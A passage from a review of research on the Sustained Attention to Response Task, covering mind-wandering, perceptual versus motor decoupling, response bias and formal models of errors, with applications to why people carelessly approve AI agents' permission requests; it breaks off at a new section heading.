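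The correlation was weaker in a larger sample. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, analysed results from 310 students who did a ten-minute online SART in which only about 5 per cent of trials were no-go. Average ratings of mind-wandering correlated at -.23 with a measure of accuracy that combined go and no-go trials, and at .22 with the variability of response times. Each correlation accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between people.

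Rumination, or dwelling repeatedly on negative thoughts, may be more closely connected with errors than off-task thought in general. In *State rumination predicts inhibitory control failures*, 53 young people at risk of a relapse into depression did the SART with thought probes. Those who reported ruminating more often made more commission errors (a correlation of .44) and pressed faster (-.41 with response time), but did not miss significantly more go trials. The researchers excluded participants who never reported ruminating or never reported thinking about the task, and four who pressed on every no-go trial, so the correlations might differ in a less selected group.

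These correlations look small beside the gap between 24 and 89 per cent in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, but the two results measure different things. That experiment compared moments when people felt fully on task with moments when they felt fully off it. The correlations are between people, so they also depend on everything else that makes one person more error-prone than another, including their preferred pace.

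It also depends on people judging their own attention by the same standard, which they may not do. Jin and colleagues suspected that some of their participants were readier than others to call a thought off-task. The form of the question may also matter. Compton and colleagues told students to choose "mind-wandering" whenever they were thinking about something else, and the students chose it for nearly half of the SART probes. Schwartzman and colleagues used a five-point scale from completely on-task to completely off-task, and the average rating was only 1.6. Nazari, Fitzgerald and Kazemi (2025), in *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*, reviewed 555 studies and concluded that self-reports are prone to bias and that behavioural tasks are not very sensitive to spontaneous mind-wandering. It is therefore difficult to check one against the other.

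Schwartzman and colleagues also found that, from the first third of the ten-minute task to the last, accuracy fell by about 7 per cent on average and ratings of mind-wandering rose by about 26 per cent. The students whose accuracy fell most tended to be those whose mind-wandering increased most (r = -.48). This correlation is stronger than the one between the overall averages, and it does not depend on where each student started. But each third of the task contained only five no-go trials and five probes, and losing interest might have led students both to make less effort and to let their minds wander. Students who said they were more motivated or interested did report a smaller increase in mind-wandering.

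### Does mind-wandering cause the errors?

There is a reasonable case that mind wandering helps cause errors. Errors and off-task reports occur close together, both become more frequent over a session, and similar brain activity accompanies both. Manly and colleagues thought the task required people to keep renewing their intention to hold back, and a person whose attention is elsewhere has stopped doing that. But the experimenters did not control when people's minds wandered, so the evidence is correlational.

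Some of the association could come from how people answer the probes. Few people can say with confidence what they were thinking several seconds ago, but they often know that they have just pressed for a 3, and they may treat that mistake as evidence that their attention had lapsed. This could have happened in Hawkins and colleagues' study, because they asked about the previous trial and counted errors on that same trial.

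Noticed errors are unlikely to fully explain the link between reported mind-wandering and performance, though. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, about 70 per cent of the three-trial windows would have contained no no-go trial, so a commission error was impossible in them. Errors in the remaining windows can hardly account for an average speed difference of 85 milliseconds. Schwartzman and colleagues placed at least eight go trials before every probe, so participants had not just made a commission error when they answered. Those who reported more mind-wandering were still less accurate. However, people might have judged their attention from an earlier mistake, or from a feeling that they had been pressing too fast.

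Jin and colleagues' results provide a further test, because every probe came directly after a no-go trial. If people based their answers mainly on whether they had just made an error, the difference in accuracy should have been especially clear, but it was small. The test is weak, because people made few errors at that slow pace and often had no error to notice.

It is also possible that the rhythm of the task causes both mind-wandering and errors. Pressing on the beat leaves the mind free to wander, and the quick rhythm leaves little time to stop for a 3. Compton and colleagues' students estimated that their minds had wandered for 55 per cent of the SART but only 45 per cent of the harder Stroop test, which fits the idea that minds wander more during easy tasks. However, if a fast rhythm were the main cause of both wandering and errors, speeding up should predict off-task thoughts more consistently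 than it did in McVay and Kane's large sample.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to make people's minds wander more while keeping their pace the same, or change their pace without affecting their thoughts. Wilson and colleagues came close to the second by making no-go trials rarer. Errors rose steeply, but unrelated thoughts did not increase. People may therefore be able to make many of these errors while still thinking about the task.

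That would matter for approval prompts, which often interrupt other work. A person might approve a harmful request while thinking hard about the job they had given the agent, and if asked, they would truthfully say that their mind had been on their work.

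## Do people miss the no-go stimulus, or see it too late to stop?

Someone who presses for a 3 may never have identified it, or may have identified it only after starting to press. Researchers have argued over this for more than a decade, and two papers with opposite titles revived the argument in 2024 and 2025. Healthy people nearly always know that they have made an error, so most errors probably don't come from failing to identify the digit at all. It is much less clear whether people identify it in time to stop.

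The remedy for careless approval depends on why it happens. A person who approves a harmful request without reading it needs something that gets them to read it. If they understand the request just after clicking, a short delay or a chance to undo the approval might be enough. If they read it in time but approve it because requests are almost always harmless, they need a reason to be more cautious.

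Researchers have proposed a similar range of explanations for the SART:

- *Perceptual decoupling*: attention has turned inward, so the person looks at the 3 without properly identifying it, and presses out of habit.
- *Motor decoupling*: the person is paying attention and identifies the 3, but a fast, prepared press goes ahead before they can stop it.
- *Response bias*: the person is so ready to press that they do so on very little evidence.

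Head and Helton posed this question in the title of a 2013 paper, *Perceptual decoupling or motor decoupling?* According to Wilson and colleagues, they made people move a mouse pointer towards each stimulus before they could click. The extra movement slowed people down, and they made fewer errors. This could be because people had already identified the stimulus and only needed longer to stop. But the delay might also have given people whose minds had wandered time to return their attention to the screen and identify the stimulus, which researchers call recoupling.

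### Waiting after the digit has gone

Each digit in the standard SART appears for 250 milliseconds, which might be long enough for recoupling. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling or trigger happiness*, therefore cut this to 50 milliseconds, about the shortest time in which people can reliably recognise a digit. People still made fewer errors when they had to wait before pressing. However, an image can remain briefly in visual memory after it disappears, and the usual mask may not erase it.

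In the follow-up experiment, which compared the SART with the reversed rule, Bedi and colleagues used a stronger mask, built from line segments like those in the digits so that it would completely hide any digit it covered. They randomly assigned 78 people to four groups. Two groups did the SART and two pressed only for the 3. In one group of each kind, people responded as soon as they could. In the other, they waited for the lines of the mask to thin, 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared. The table shows how often people responded wrongly to a 3.

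| | Responded at once | Waited for the mask to change |
|---|---|---|
| SART (hold back for a 3) | 38% | 26% |
| Reversed rule (press only for a 3) | about 6% | about 6% |

Waiting reduced SART errors by about a third, even though people could no longer look back at the digit. Bedi and colleagues concluded that people had been too ready to press and that waiting made them more cautious. In their signal detection analysis, the SART results were about 40,000 times more likely if waiting changed response bias than if it did not, which is very strong support for the claim about caution. The evidence that waiting did not change how well people could tell the digits apart was much weaker, at less than three to one.

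They also compared the two rows of the table. The 3 looked the same under both rules, yet people who responded at once were 6.6 times as likely to get it wrong in the SART. If people in the SART also failed to identify 6 per cent of the 3s, and pressed for all of those, that would account for only about a sixth of their errors.

This calculation assumes that people fail to identify the 3 equally often under both rules, but constant pressing might make such failures more common. Bedi and colleagues doubt this because people can do nothing for most of the reversed task, whereas in the SART they must at least notice each digit arrive. But people can notice that something has appeared without identifying it. In *Abrupt vs. gradual visual onsets in go/no-go sustained attention tasks*, Robison (2022) found that people pressed faster and made more no-go errors when digits appeared and disappeared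 abruptly and stayed only briefly. Robison took this as a shift towards speed at the expense of accuracy, but the same result would also be expected if a sudden appearance were enough to prompt a press.

The reversed rule may also hide some lapses. If Robertson and colleagues were right that a rare target can trigger a practised key press by itself, people might be just as inattentive under this rule and still respond correctly to most of the 3s.

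The errors that remained after the wait, on about one 3 in four, are the hardest to explain. People had 450 milliseconds to decide, longer than a whole response usually takes in the SART, so anyone who had identified the 3 and only needed more time should have been able to hold back. The change in the mask may have become a new signal to press, or these people may not have identified the digit. Waiting might also have kept people more attentive by breaking the rhythm of the task. If so, it would have prevented some lapses, and the fall in errors would not show that people had identified the 3s all along.

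### Weaker brain responses and poorer memory

In their 2025 comment, Shelat and Giesbrecht dispute the claim that perceptual decoupling is unlikely in the SART. They rely mainly on two older studies that looked for signs of inattention in brain activity and memory.

In the first, *Going AWOL in the brain*, 22 people pressed for digits and held back for the letter X, with a new character appearing about every two seconds. The researchers measured the P300, a rise in electrical activity that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant to the task. It tends to be larger when people pay more attention to the stimulus. At one electrode towards the back of the head, the P300 averaged 6.0 microvolts before errors, about a fifth lower than the 7.4 before correct withholds.

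Shelat and Giesbrecht consider this strong evidence of decoupling, although the measurements came from the six digits before each X, not from the X itself. The results suggest that people processed the stimuli less fully before an error, but they don't show whether people identified the X. The average could also be the same whether the response was slightly weaker to every digit or almost absent for one digit in five. Electrical responses in the first 200 milliseconds, which reflect basic visual processing, did not differ reliably, so any loss probably came at a later stage.

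A smaller P300 could even fit the response bias account. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, treat largely the same signal as a running total of the evidence for a decision, which rises until the person commits to a response. If so, the signal might be smaller before errors because people needed less evidence before pressing.

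The second study, deBettencourt, Keene and colleagues' *Real-time triggering reveals concurrent lapses of attention and working memory*, is the one in which people remembered coloured shapes less well after fast presses. Each display contained six circles or six squares, and squares appeared on 10 per cent of trials. People also remembered the colours less well after pressing the wrong key for squares than after pressing the right one.

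The squares called for a different key, so these errors were wrong key presses, not failures to withhold a response. Only the shape mattered for choosing a key, so a person could recognise the squares and still not store six colours. The memory results are therefore good evidence that people sometimes take in less of a display, but weaker evidence that they miss the feature that determines their response.

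Shelat and Giesbrecht also argue more generally that some decoupling is likely during the SART, because people's minds often wander during the task and other research has found that people process their surroundings less when their minds wander. Bedi and colleagues allow that decoupling may occur, and deny only that it is common enough to explain most of the errors. Shelat and Giesbrecht accept that commission errors can have other causes, and they want researchers to rely less on these errors as a measure of lapsing attention. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Decoupling probably happens during the SART, but neither of the older studies shows that it causes most commission errors.

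### Does noticing an error mean seeing the digit in time?

People seem to know when they have pressed for a 3. Participants were aware of 99.1 per cent of their commission errors, according to a finding Wilson and colleagues cite from *Impaired sustained attention and error awareness in traumatic brain injury* (McAvinue, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2005). The figure presumably describes the healthy participants, because those with brain injuries were less aware of their errors. Wilson and colleagues also argue that people could not slow down after their errors unless they were paying attention to the task.

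But people notice the error after they press. In the original SART, a wrong press might come about 330 milliseconds after the 3 appeared, leaving about 820 milliseconds before the next digit. A person could press without having identified the 3, recognise it a moment later and truthfully report the mistake. Awareness of the error shows that the person identified the 3 at some point, but their attention may have been elsewhere and they may have identified it too late to stop.

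Murphy and colleagues' experiment shows that people can keep processing a stimulus after responding to it. Their 28 participants saw colour names printed in various colours. They were to press a button when the word and its colour differed, and to hold back when the two matched or when the same word appeared twice in a row. About one trial in nine was a no-go trial. Participants who realised they had pressed wrongly were to report it immediately with a second button.

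After a wrong press, the evidence signal kept rising if the person went on to report the error. It rose more steeply before quicker reports, but reached about the same height just before every report. By then the word had usually been off the screen for more than half a second. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, a review of such research, explains that this could happen because a person commits to a response before they have processed all the evidence, and what they process afterwards contradicts it.

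However, from about 120 milliseconds before the press, brain activity already differed between errors that people would report and errors that they would not. *Distinct neural markers of evidence accumulation index metacognitive processing* also found that activity before and after a decision predicted whether people wanted to change their minds. A person may therefore begin to register a mistake just before making it, when it is probably too late to stop, which would be very close to motor decoupling.

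The speed of the errors suggests two kinds. The errors people noticed were faster than correct presses (457 milliseconds compared with 511), while those they didn't notice were slower (543). A person who presses hastily may realise the mistake as soon as they finish processing the word. With a slow error, they have had more time but may never work out that they should have held back. Most SART errors look hasty, since they tend to follow fast pressing and people nearly always notice them.

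Murphy and colleagues' participants reported only 68 per cent of their errors, a much lower share than in the SART. The task's rules were harder to apply, and someone could read a word correctly but forget that it had also been the previous one. High awareness of errors may therefore depend on a rule as simple as "don't press for 3".

Whether people notice their errors also depends on the person and the kind of task. McAvinue and colleagues compared 18 people with brain injuries and 16 controls, and found that people who were worse at sustaining attention were less aware of their errors. The correlation was strong even after they accounted for injury severity, and appeared again in a second sample. In *Characterising error-awareness of attentional lapses and inhibitory control failures*, people with brain injuries noticed fewer of their errors than controls did when the no-go stimulus was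 part of a predictable sequence, but not when the order was random. Inattention may therefore make people more likely to make an error and less likely to notice it.

Slowing down is weaker evidence of awareness than a report, because some part of the brain can register an error without the person knowing about it. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) asked participants to look away from a stimulus that appeared to one side, but participants often looked towards it by reflex. Even when they were unaware of having done this, they almost always corrected the eye movement at once.

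### Asking people which digit they saw

*Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025) describes a more direct test. Students did an online SART in which the digits 0 to 9 repeated in order, so they soon knew which digit came next. For one group, the 160th and last digit was a 3 where they expected a go digit, and about 80 per cent of them pressed. In another group, the last digit was a 3 in its usual place, and 22 per cent still pressed.

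The researchers then asked the students to type the last digit they had seen. Of those who had pressed for the unexpected 3, 73 per cent typed the right digit, the same percentage as among those who had held back. If the students who pressed had been perceptually decoupled, they should have done worse. The percentages imply that only 22 students held back, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A correct answer also doesn't show when the student identified the digit, because the question came after the press. A wrong answer is equally hard to interpret, because more than a quarter of those who had correctly held back gave one.

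The students' speed just beforehand predicted the error much better. Those who pressed for the 3 had responded to the previous digit in 263 milliseconds on average, compared with 421 for those who held back. Many of the fast responders had probably prepared the next press before the 3 appeared. Their errors support the idea that people press too readily, but these students had good reason to expect a go digit, and people are much less certain of what comes next in the usual random order.

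Students who met the unexpected 3 also rated their thoughts as 9 points further from the task, on a 100-point scale, than students whose sequence ended as expected. This supports the suspicion that people infer lapses of attention partly from their mistakes. *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?* found a similar effect from giving people false feedback about their performance.

### One error with several causes

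Seli (2016), in *The Attention-Lapse and Motor Decoupling accounts of SART performance*, argues that the two accounts are not mutually exclusive. Different errors may have different causes, and inattention and a failure to stop could both contribute to the same error. Suppose a person starts thinking about dinner, stops checking the digits and begins to press faster. When a 3 appears, they recognise it 50 milliseconds too late to stop the press already under way. They might have stopped it if they had been paying attention.

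Response bias can combine with perceptual decoupling in much the same way. A person who has not identified a digit will probably press in the SART, where pressing is right eight times out of nine, and do nothing under the reversed rule. The same lapse would usually cause an error on a no-go trial in the SART, but only a missed 3 in the reversed task. If having to wait made people more willing to hold back when unsure, they would make fewer commission errors without identifying any more digits.

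If errors have several causes, a remedy's success does not show which cause was responsible. In *Value-driven attentional capture prevents commission errors in real time*, Shelat and Giesbrecht had people search for a target in a monotonous task and occasionally added a distractor in an eye-catching colour. People made fewer errors when the distractor appeared, and Shelat and Giesbrecht concluded that it had brought their attention back to the task. But a distractor that slowed people down could have helped them for the same reason that a delay does. Colours that people had learned to associate with a reward helped more, but this extra benefit faded as the task went on.

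Failing to take in the request may be a more common cause of wrong approvals than failing to identify the digit is of SART errors. People can identify a digit after seeing it for a twentieth of a second, so even someone who is barely paying attention will usually recognise a 3, if only after pressing. A permission request can take several seconds to read. A user may see that an agent wants to delete something and click before finding out what, and they would not have read enough to realise a moment later that they had made a mistake.

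## Which models explain why people press?

Two formal models show how a person could press for a 3 before deciding anything about it. In the first, people choose on each trial between pressing at once and checking the digit, and pressing at once becomes more attractive the longer it goes unpunished. In the second, a press timed to the beat of the task races against the decision and sometimes finishes first. The choice model offers a reason why people speed up before errors and slow down after them, but the race model matches the exact timing of presses much better.

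### Clicking or checking

Peebles and Bothell (2004), in *Modelling performance in the sustained attention to response task*, built their model in ACT-R, a computer framework that simulates thinking as a series of if-then rules. Their simulated person looks at a screen, clicks a mouse and has two strategies:

- *Encode and click*: click as soon as anything appears.
- *Encode and check*: identify the digit first, and click only if it is a go digit.

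*The Effects of Response Probability on Commission Errors* (Bedi, 2015) explains that the strategies start with equal utility. Each strategy's utility then changes from trial to trial, depending on its successes, its failures and the time it takes. The simulated person tends to use whichever strategy has the higher utility at that moment. Clicking is faster and fails on only one trial in nine, so it usually does well.

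Gray, Schoelles and Sims, in *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy*, set out the standard ACT-R rule of the time for calculating utility:

U = PG - C + noise

P = successes / (successes + failures)

C = total time spent / (successes + failures)

P is the share of past uses in which the strategy succeeded, and C is the average time it took. G is the value of success measured in seconds, roughly how long a person would be willing to spend on the goal. The noise is a small random amount added at each choice, so the simulated person sometimes chooses the strategy with the lower utility. Gray and colleagues note that the simulated person settles too early on whatever worked first if there is too little noise, and never settles if there is too much.

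This example of the rule uses illustrative numbers, not Peebles and Bothell's, and leaves out the noise. Suppose clicking takes 0.3 seconds, checking takes 0.4 seconds and G is 0.8 seconds. Both strategies start with a record of four successes that took 0.35 seconds each, so both have a utility of 0.8 - 0.35 = 0.45. The example assumes that clicking wins this initial tie.

| What has happened | Utility of clicking | Utility of checking |
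|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Four go digits, all clicked | 0.475 | 0.450 |
| Four more go digits, all clicked | 0.483 | 0.450 |
| A 3, clicked by mistake | 0.423 | 0.450 |
| Three digits, all checked | 0.423 | 0.429 |
| Two more digits, both checked | 0.423 | 0.422 |
| A go digit, clicked | 0.429 | 0.422 |

Each correct click brings the average time for clicking closer to 0.3 seconds, which raises clicking's utility. After the error, clicking has succeeded 12 times out of 13. Its utility is now 0.8 × 12/13 - 0.315, or 0.423, so checking has the higher utility. But each check brings the average time for checking closer to 0.4 seconds, which lowers checking's utility. After five checks, checking has the lower utility, and the simulated person goes back to clicking.

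The same process produces the speeding up before errors. Only a click can produce an error, and clicks tend to come in runs because utilities change gradually. The trials before an error are therefore mostly fast clicks, while those before a correct withhold include more slow checks. Robertson and colleagues' healthy volunteers showed both patterns, and Bedi points out that a fixed trade-off between speed and accuracy would produce neither.

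This process doesn't require attention to lapse, which Bedi regards as a challenge to the view that SART errors measure sustained attention. However, someone who clicks responds without first identifying the digit, much as in perceptual decoupling. In perceptual decoupling, the person fails to check because their mind has drifted, while Peebles and Bothell's simulated person doesn't check because checking has not been worth the time.

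### When does clicking pay?

In the example, a person who always clicked would have an average utility of 8G/9 - 0.3. One who always checked, and never misread a digit, would average G - 0.4. Always clicking is better if G is below 0.9 seconds, because G/9 is then less than the 0.1 seconds that clicking saves.

With ACT-R's default G of 20 seconds, the single error in the example would leave clicking 1.5 seconds behind checking, and clicking could catch up only through noise. The basic rule can therefore reproduce people's frequent errors only if the simulated person cares little about each trial or chooses quite erratically. Caring little may be realistic, since a wrong press in the SART carries no penalty.

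The same calculation applies to approval prompts. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that reading a request takes five seconds and always reveals whether it is harmful. Approving without reading saves 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for each harmful request let through. By this rule, reading is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful request is worth more than that much of the user's time. It often would be, but a user who has never encountered a harmful request may not know it.

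The rule also gives every past trial the same weight, so a single error matters less as the record grows. In the example, the error lowers the utility of clicking by 0.06. After 200 correct clicks, it would lower it by only about 0.004, and the simulated person would hardly slow down. Later versions of ACT-R avoid this problem. According to *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of teaching notes, the current rule is

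U(new) = U + a(R - t - U)

where R is the reward, t the time taken to obtain it and *a* a number that sets the speed of learning. Each outcome moves the utility a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result, so recent trials always count for more than old ones.

### If nobody notices the error

Clicking loses utility only when the simulated person registers a failure. Gray and colleagues observed what can happen when no failure is registered, in a task where people copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks from one window to another. A grey panel covered the pattern, and removing it took up to 3.2 seconds. People memorised more blocks at each look when this delay was longer.

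The standard rule did not reproduce this. In the second half of the session, the simulated person placed only one block per look, however long the delay. Each look led to at least one correct block, so every strategy counted as fully successful and the simulation settled on the fastest. The simulation came much closer to people's behaviour when Gray and colleagues counted each forgotten block as a failure.

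A user who approves a harmful request and never finds out is in a similar position, because the approval looks like another success and nothing lowers the utility of clicking. In the SART, by contrast, people notice almost all of their errors, so they keep getting reasons to slow down. The block-copying experiment is also a reason for some caution in applying the rule to approvals, because people took more care than the basic rule predicted.

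### How well does it match the response times?

Hawkins and colleagues compared Peebles and Bothell's results with the behaviour of real participants. They accept that the model gives about the right numbers of commission and omission errors, but object that it produces no meaningful differences in response times. The utility rule can make the simulated person speed up and slow down in the right places, as in the example, but the changes were apparently too small to match people's.

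The model also has only two strategies, so it cannot account for how mistaken presses sped up in Bedi's later experiment, which used ten proportions of go trials.

The model is also limited to describing the average of a group, whereas Hawkins and colleagues wanted one that could reproduce every press by every person.

### Presses that take no account of the digit

In most quick decision tasks, responses begin abruptly after a delay, peak quickly, and then tail off slowly. In Hawkins and colleagues' study of 19 students, presses instead built up gradually, starting within 150 milliseconds of the digit, and for most students the distribution was nearly a symmetrical bell curve.

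Up to a certain response time, which differed between students, the times of wrong presses for a 3 followed almost exactly the same distribution as those of presses for other digits. After that time, there were no wrong presses. It looked as if each student had been about to press whatever the digit was, and could prevent the press only if they recognised the 3 before pressing.

Psychologists usually explain quick decisions with evidence accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence for each possible response until one total reaches a threshold. These models can produce errors that are faster than correct responses by making fast responses more likely to be wrong. However, the students' very fast presses were correct about eight times in nine, because eight in nine digits called for a press.

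Encode and click would also produce presses that ignore which digit appeared. But it starts only once something appears, and in ACT-R, choosing and applying one rule takes 50 milliseconds, on top of the time needed to see the digit and move the finger. This makes presses within 150 milliseconds hard to explain. More likely, the person started preparing them before the digit appeared.

### A race between a decision and a rhythm

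Hawkins and colleagues therefore proposed the rhythmic race model, in which three processes race on each trial. As in an ordinary decision, one gathers evidence for pressing and another gathers evidence for holding back. The third produces a press timed to the rhythm of the task, whatever the digit is. Whichever process finishes first determines what the person does.

For each process, let *f*(t) be how likely it is to finish at exactly time t, and *F*(t) the chance that it has finished by then. The likelihood of a press at time t is

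f_go(1 - F_nogo)(1 - F_rhythm) + f_rhythm(1 - F_go)(1 - F_nogo)

where every term depends on t. The first half covers presses that come from a decision: the evidence for pressing reaches its threshold at time t, and neither of the other processes has finished yet. The second half covers rhythmic presses, where the timed press is ready at time t and the decision is still incomplete.

Suppose that, by a given moment, the evidence for pressing would have reached its threshold on 50 per cent of trials, the evidence for holding back would have reached its threshold on 40 per cent, and the rhythmic press would have been ready on 10 per cent. A go decision that finishes at that moment wins if neither of the other two has already finished, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. A rhythmic press that finishes at the same moment wins with probability 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent.

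The person holds back if the evidence for doing so arrives first. This produces no visible response, so Hawkins and colleagues add up the chance over all possible times:

P(hold back) = ∫ f_nogo(1 - F_go)(1 - F_rhythm) dt

This explains why the wrong presses stop. Once the person identifies the 3 and decides to hold back, the race ends, so a rhythmic press that would have come later does not happen.

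Hawkins and colleagues modeled the decision with the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence rises in a straight line until it reaches a threshold. The starting level and rate of increase vary randomly from trial to trial. The response time is the time the evidence takes to reach the threshold, plus a fixed time for seeing the digit and moving the finger.

The times of the rhythmic press follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters:

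F_rhythm(t) = 1 - e^(-(t/λ)^k)

The shape, *k*, describes how consistent the timing of the presses is. If *k* is below 1, presses are most likely right at the start and become steadily less likely. If *k* is above 1, they cluster around a particular time, and a larger *k* means a tighter cluster. The scale, λ, stretches or compresses the whole curve, so it reflects the pace of the rhythm. About 63 per cent of rhythmic presses would be ready by time λ if nothing stopped them.

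With the group's typical values (*k* of 1.94 and λ of 0.95 seconds), half of the rhythmic presses would take longer than about 0.8 seconds. Most decisions finish well before that, so a rhythmic press comes first only when it happens to be early. Such a press would be ready within 150 milliseconds of the digit on about 3 per cent of trials, and within 300 milliseconds on about 10 per cent.

Hawkins and colleagues call the rhythm an insurance policy. A person who presses on every beat responds correctly to eight out of nine digits without looking at any of them, so they can continue the task while their mind wanders.

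### How well the race fits

The researchers fitted the model to all the students' presses and compared it with five alternatives. Two had no rhythm. Another two were either-or models, in which each response comes entirely from a decision or entirely from some other process, with no race between them. The researchers measured fit with DIC, a score that improves with accuracy and worsens with complexity. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence.

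| Model | DIC |
|---|---|
| Race with a rhythmic press (Weibull times) | -26,984 |
| Either-or (Weibull times) | -26,912 |
| Either-or (all times equally likely) | -25,881 |
| Race (all times equally likely) | -22,672 |
| Decision only, with a head start for pressing | -19,757 |
| Decision only | -19,396 |

The model with a head start represents the response bias account by assuming that a person is always somewhat readier to press than to hold back. It fitted only slightly better than the model without any bias. A constant bias of this kind may explain how many errors people make, but it does not explain when they press. The rhythmic press could itself count as a kind of readiness to respond, though, so the result does not rule out bias in a broader sense.

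The race model scored 72 points better than the best either-or model. Data from one student, who pressed very early unusually often, strongly favoured the either-or model. Without that student, the race model led by more than 430 points.

This comparison may be a little unfair to the alternatives. Hawkins and colleagues assumed, as is usual, that half of the responses from the other process are presses and half are not. In the SART, people press for almost every go digit, so that assumption would predict too many missed presses unless the other process was rare. An either-or model in which the person always presses when not deciding would be closer to Peebles and Bothell's clicking strategy, and could have done better.

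### Errors without the rhythm

Surprisingly, in the fitted decision process, the evidence for pressing rose almost as fast when the digit was a 3 (an average rate of 3.42) as when it was a go digit (3.50). A 3 also set off evidence for holding back, at a rate of 3.60, but the difference between the rates for pressing and holding back was not reliable. In 12 of the 19 students, too, the researchers could not tell the two rates apart.

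A 3 seems to prompt a press about as strongly as any other digit does, so the person has to decide to hold back before the press happens. A rough calculation from the group's typical values suggests that the decision would come first only slightly more than half the time, even without the rhythm. The rhythm explains the very early errors, but many of the others come from a close race between two responses to the same digit, which the press wins. This explanation is similar to motor decoupling.

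### What the rhythm has to do with mind-wandering

Hawkins and colleagues fitted the model without using the students' thought reports, then estimated whether each press more likely came from a decision or from the rhythm. Before students said they were fully on task, about four presses in five looked like decisions. Before they said they were fully off task, the two sources were closer to equally likely.

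A mixture of rhythmic presses and decisions would explain why presses before off-task reports are both faster and more variable. The presses the researchers classed as rhythmic took 175 milliseconds on average, with a coefficient of variation of 0.45, compared with 352 milliseconds and 0.20 for decisions. These differences are less impressive than they look, because the researchers classified the presses largely by speed.

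When students were compared with one another, however, those who reported more mind-wandering had more variable decisions (a correlation of .66) and weaker evidence for holding back (-.58), but their rhythm was not noticeably different. In a second group, of 25 students, the same correlations were .38 and -.30, and the evidence for them was inconclusive. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that mind-wandering mainly affects the decision, with the rhythm triggering the press when the decision is slow.

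Mittner and colleagues had found something similar in 2014 with a different task, in which people sometimes received a signal to cancel a response. According to Hawkins and colleagues, people who were off task were slower to take in information, including the signal to stop, and responded on less evidence. If the same is true of the SART, mind wandering could impair perception and make people more inclined to press at the same time.

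### Breaking the rhythm

If people time their presses to the beat of the task, an irregular beat should affect their rhythm but not how they decide whether to press. Hawkins and colleagues tested this on unpublished data that they had set aside while developing the model. Each trial showed a cross for a quarter of a second, then the digit, then a blank screen. The blank always lasted 0.9 seconds for some students, and varied randomly between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds for others, with the same average.

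When the timing was irregular, the fastest presses became even faster and people made more commission errors, although one might expect them to wait for the digit. The slower half of the presses hardly changed.

The model's explanation is that people with irregular timing had a looser rhythm, with a *k* of 3.67 compared with 4.75 for those with regular timing. A looser rhythm makes some rhythmic presses earlier and others later. The late ones have no effect because a decision finishes first, but the early ones happen before the decision can finish.

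In this experiment, the clock started at the cross, because people could press before the digit. Under the fitted values, the rhythmic press would be ready within 150 milliseconds of the digit appearing on about 3 per cent of trials with regular timing and about 5 per cent with irregular timing. Within 300 milliseconds, the figures are closer, at about 15 and 16 per cent. Irregular timing therefore adds very early presses even though it makes the typical rhythmic press slightly later.

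Neither the measures of the decision nor reported mind-wandering differed reliably between the two groups, as one would expect if the timing affected only the rhythm. However, the groups had only 13 and 12 people. All 25 did both versions, but Hawkins and colleagues used only the first one each person did, because people's minds wandered more in the second. The plausible range for the difference in *k* was 0.04 to 2.15, which barely excludes zero.

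In both versions, the digit also always followed the cross by a quarter of a second, so people could have timed their presses from the cross and ignored the varying blank. Removing the cross would be a stricter test, and it might reverse the result if people then had to wait for the digit.

### Adding a wandering mind

Neither model simulates mind-wandering, but two others from 2015 do, and both build on Peebles and Bothell's work. In van Vugt and colleagues' model, the goal of attending to the task competes with the goal of following one's own thoughts. When the first goal weakens, the simulated person retrieves one memory after another until one happens to remind them of the task.

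Hiatt and Trafton proposed that the mind starts to wander at a natural break in thinking about the task, such as the moment after a response. In their model, the simulated person can then keep responding while thinking about something else.

Hawkins and colleagues judge that both models match how often people report mind-wandering reasonably well, but match their task performance less well. Van Vugt and colleagues' model produces far fewer errors than people make, and its response times vary too little. Hiatt and Trafton's model misses some features of the error rates and does not predict response times. Hawkins and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that a model of mind-wandering would determine how well the decision process runs in the race.

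### Where the predictions differ

The click-or-check model and the race model both allow a person to press without having identified the digit, but they lead to different expectations.

| | Click or check | Rhythmic race |
|---|---|---|
| Presses within 150 ms of the digit | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Speeding up before errors and slowing after them | Expected | Not explained without an addition |
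| Irregular timing | No obvious effect | More very early presses and errors |
| A longer run of go digits | More clicking, so more errors | A tighter rhythm, so fewer very early presses |

The basic race model treats every trial alike, so an error has no effect on the next trial, and the model cannot explain why people slow down after one. The click-or-check model is built around such effects but predicts little about the exact time of each press.

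The last row of the table suggests a way to test them against each other. In the click-or-check model, each success makes clicking more attractive, so people should be most likely to press wrongly for a 3 after a long run of go digits. Hawkins and colleagues looked for an effect of such runs by letting *k* change with the number of go digits since the last interruption. This improved the fit by about 140 points, and *k* rose as the run grew longer. If nothing else changed, a higher *k* would mean fewer very early presses, and so slightly fewer errors. They tried this only after seeing their main results and did not interpret it further, so it is weak evidence against the click-or-check model.

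Both processes might also be involved. A person could decide that checking is not worth the time, stop looking closely at the digits and then fall into a rhythm. An error would make them start checking again, which would slow them down for a few trials.

The difference between the models matters more for approval prompts than in the laboratory. People can fall into a rhythm when a digit appears every second or so, and perhaps when an agent sends a quick series of requests, but not when prompts arrive minutes apart. The clicking strategy requires no rhythm, only that approving without reading saves time and has seldom led to a failure the user noticed. Both are probably true of most permission requests.

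## Do errors in the task predict slips outside the laboratory?

A person's SART score only slightly predicts how often they will slip elsewhere. People who make more commission errors tend to report more everyday slips, and soldiers who do better on the task fire at fewer unarmed figures in a combat simulator, but both correlations are only about .2. The task may still be a good model of when people slip. When students carried simulated guns and almost everyone they met was an enemy, they shot about a third of the people on their own side.

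### Everyday slips

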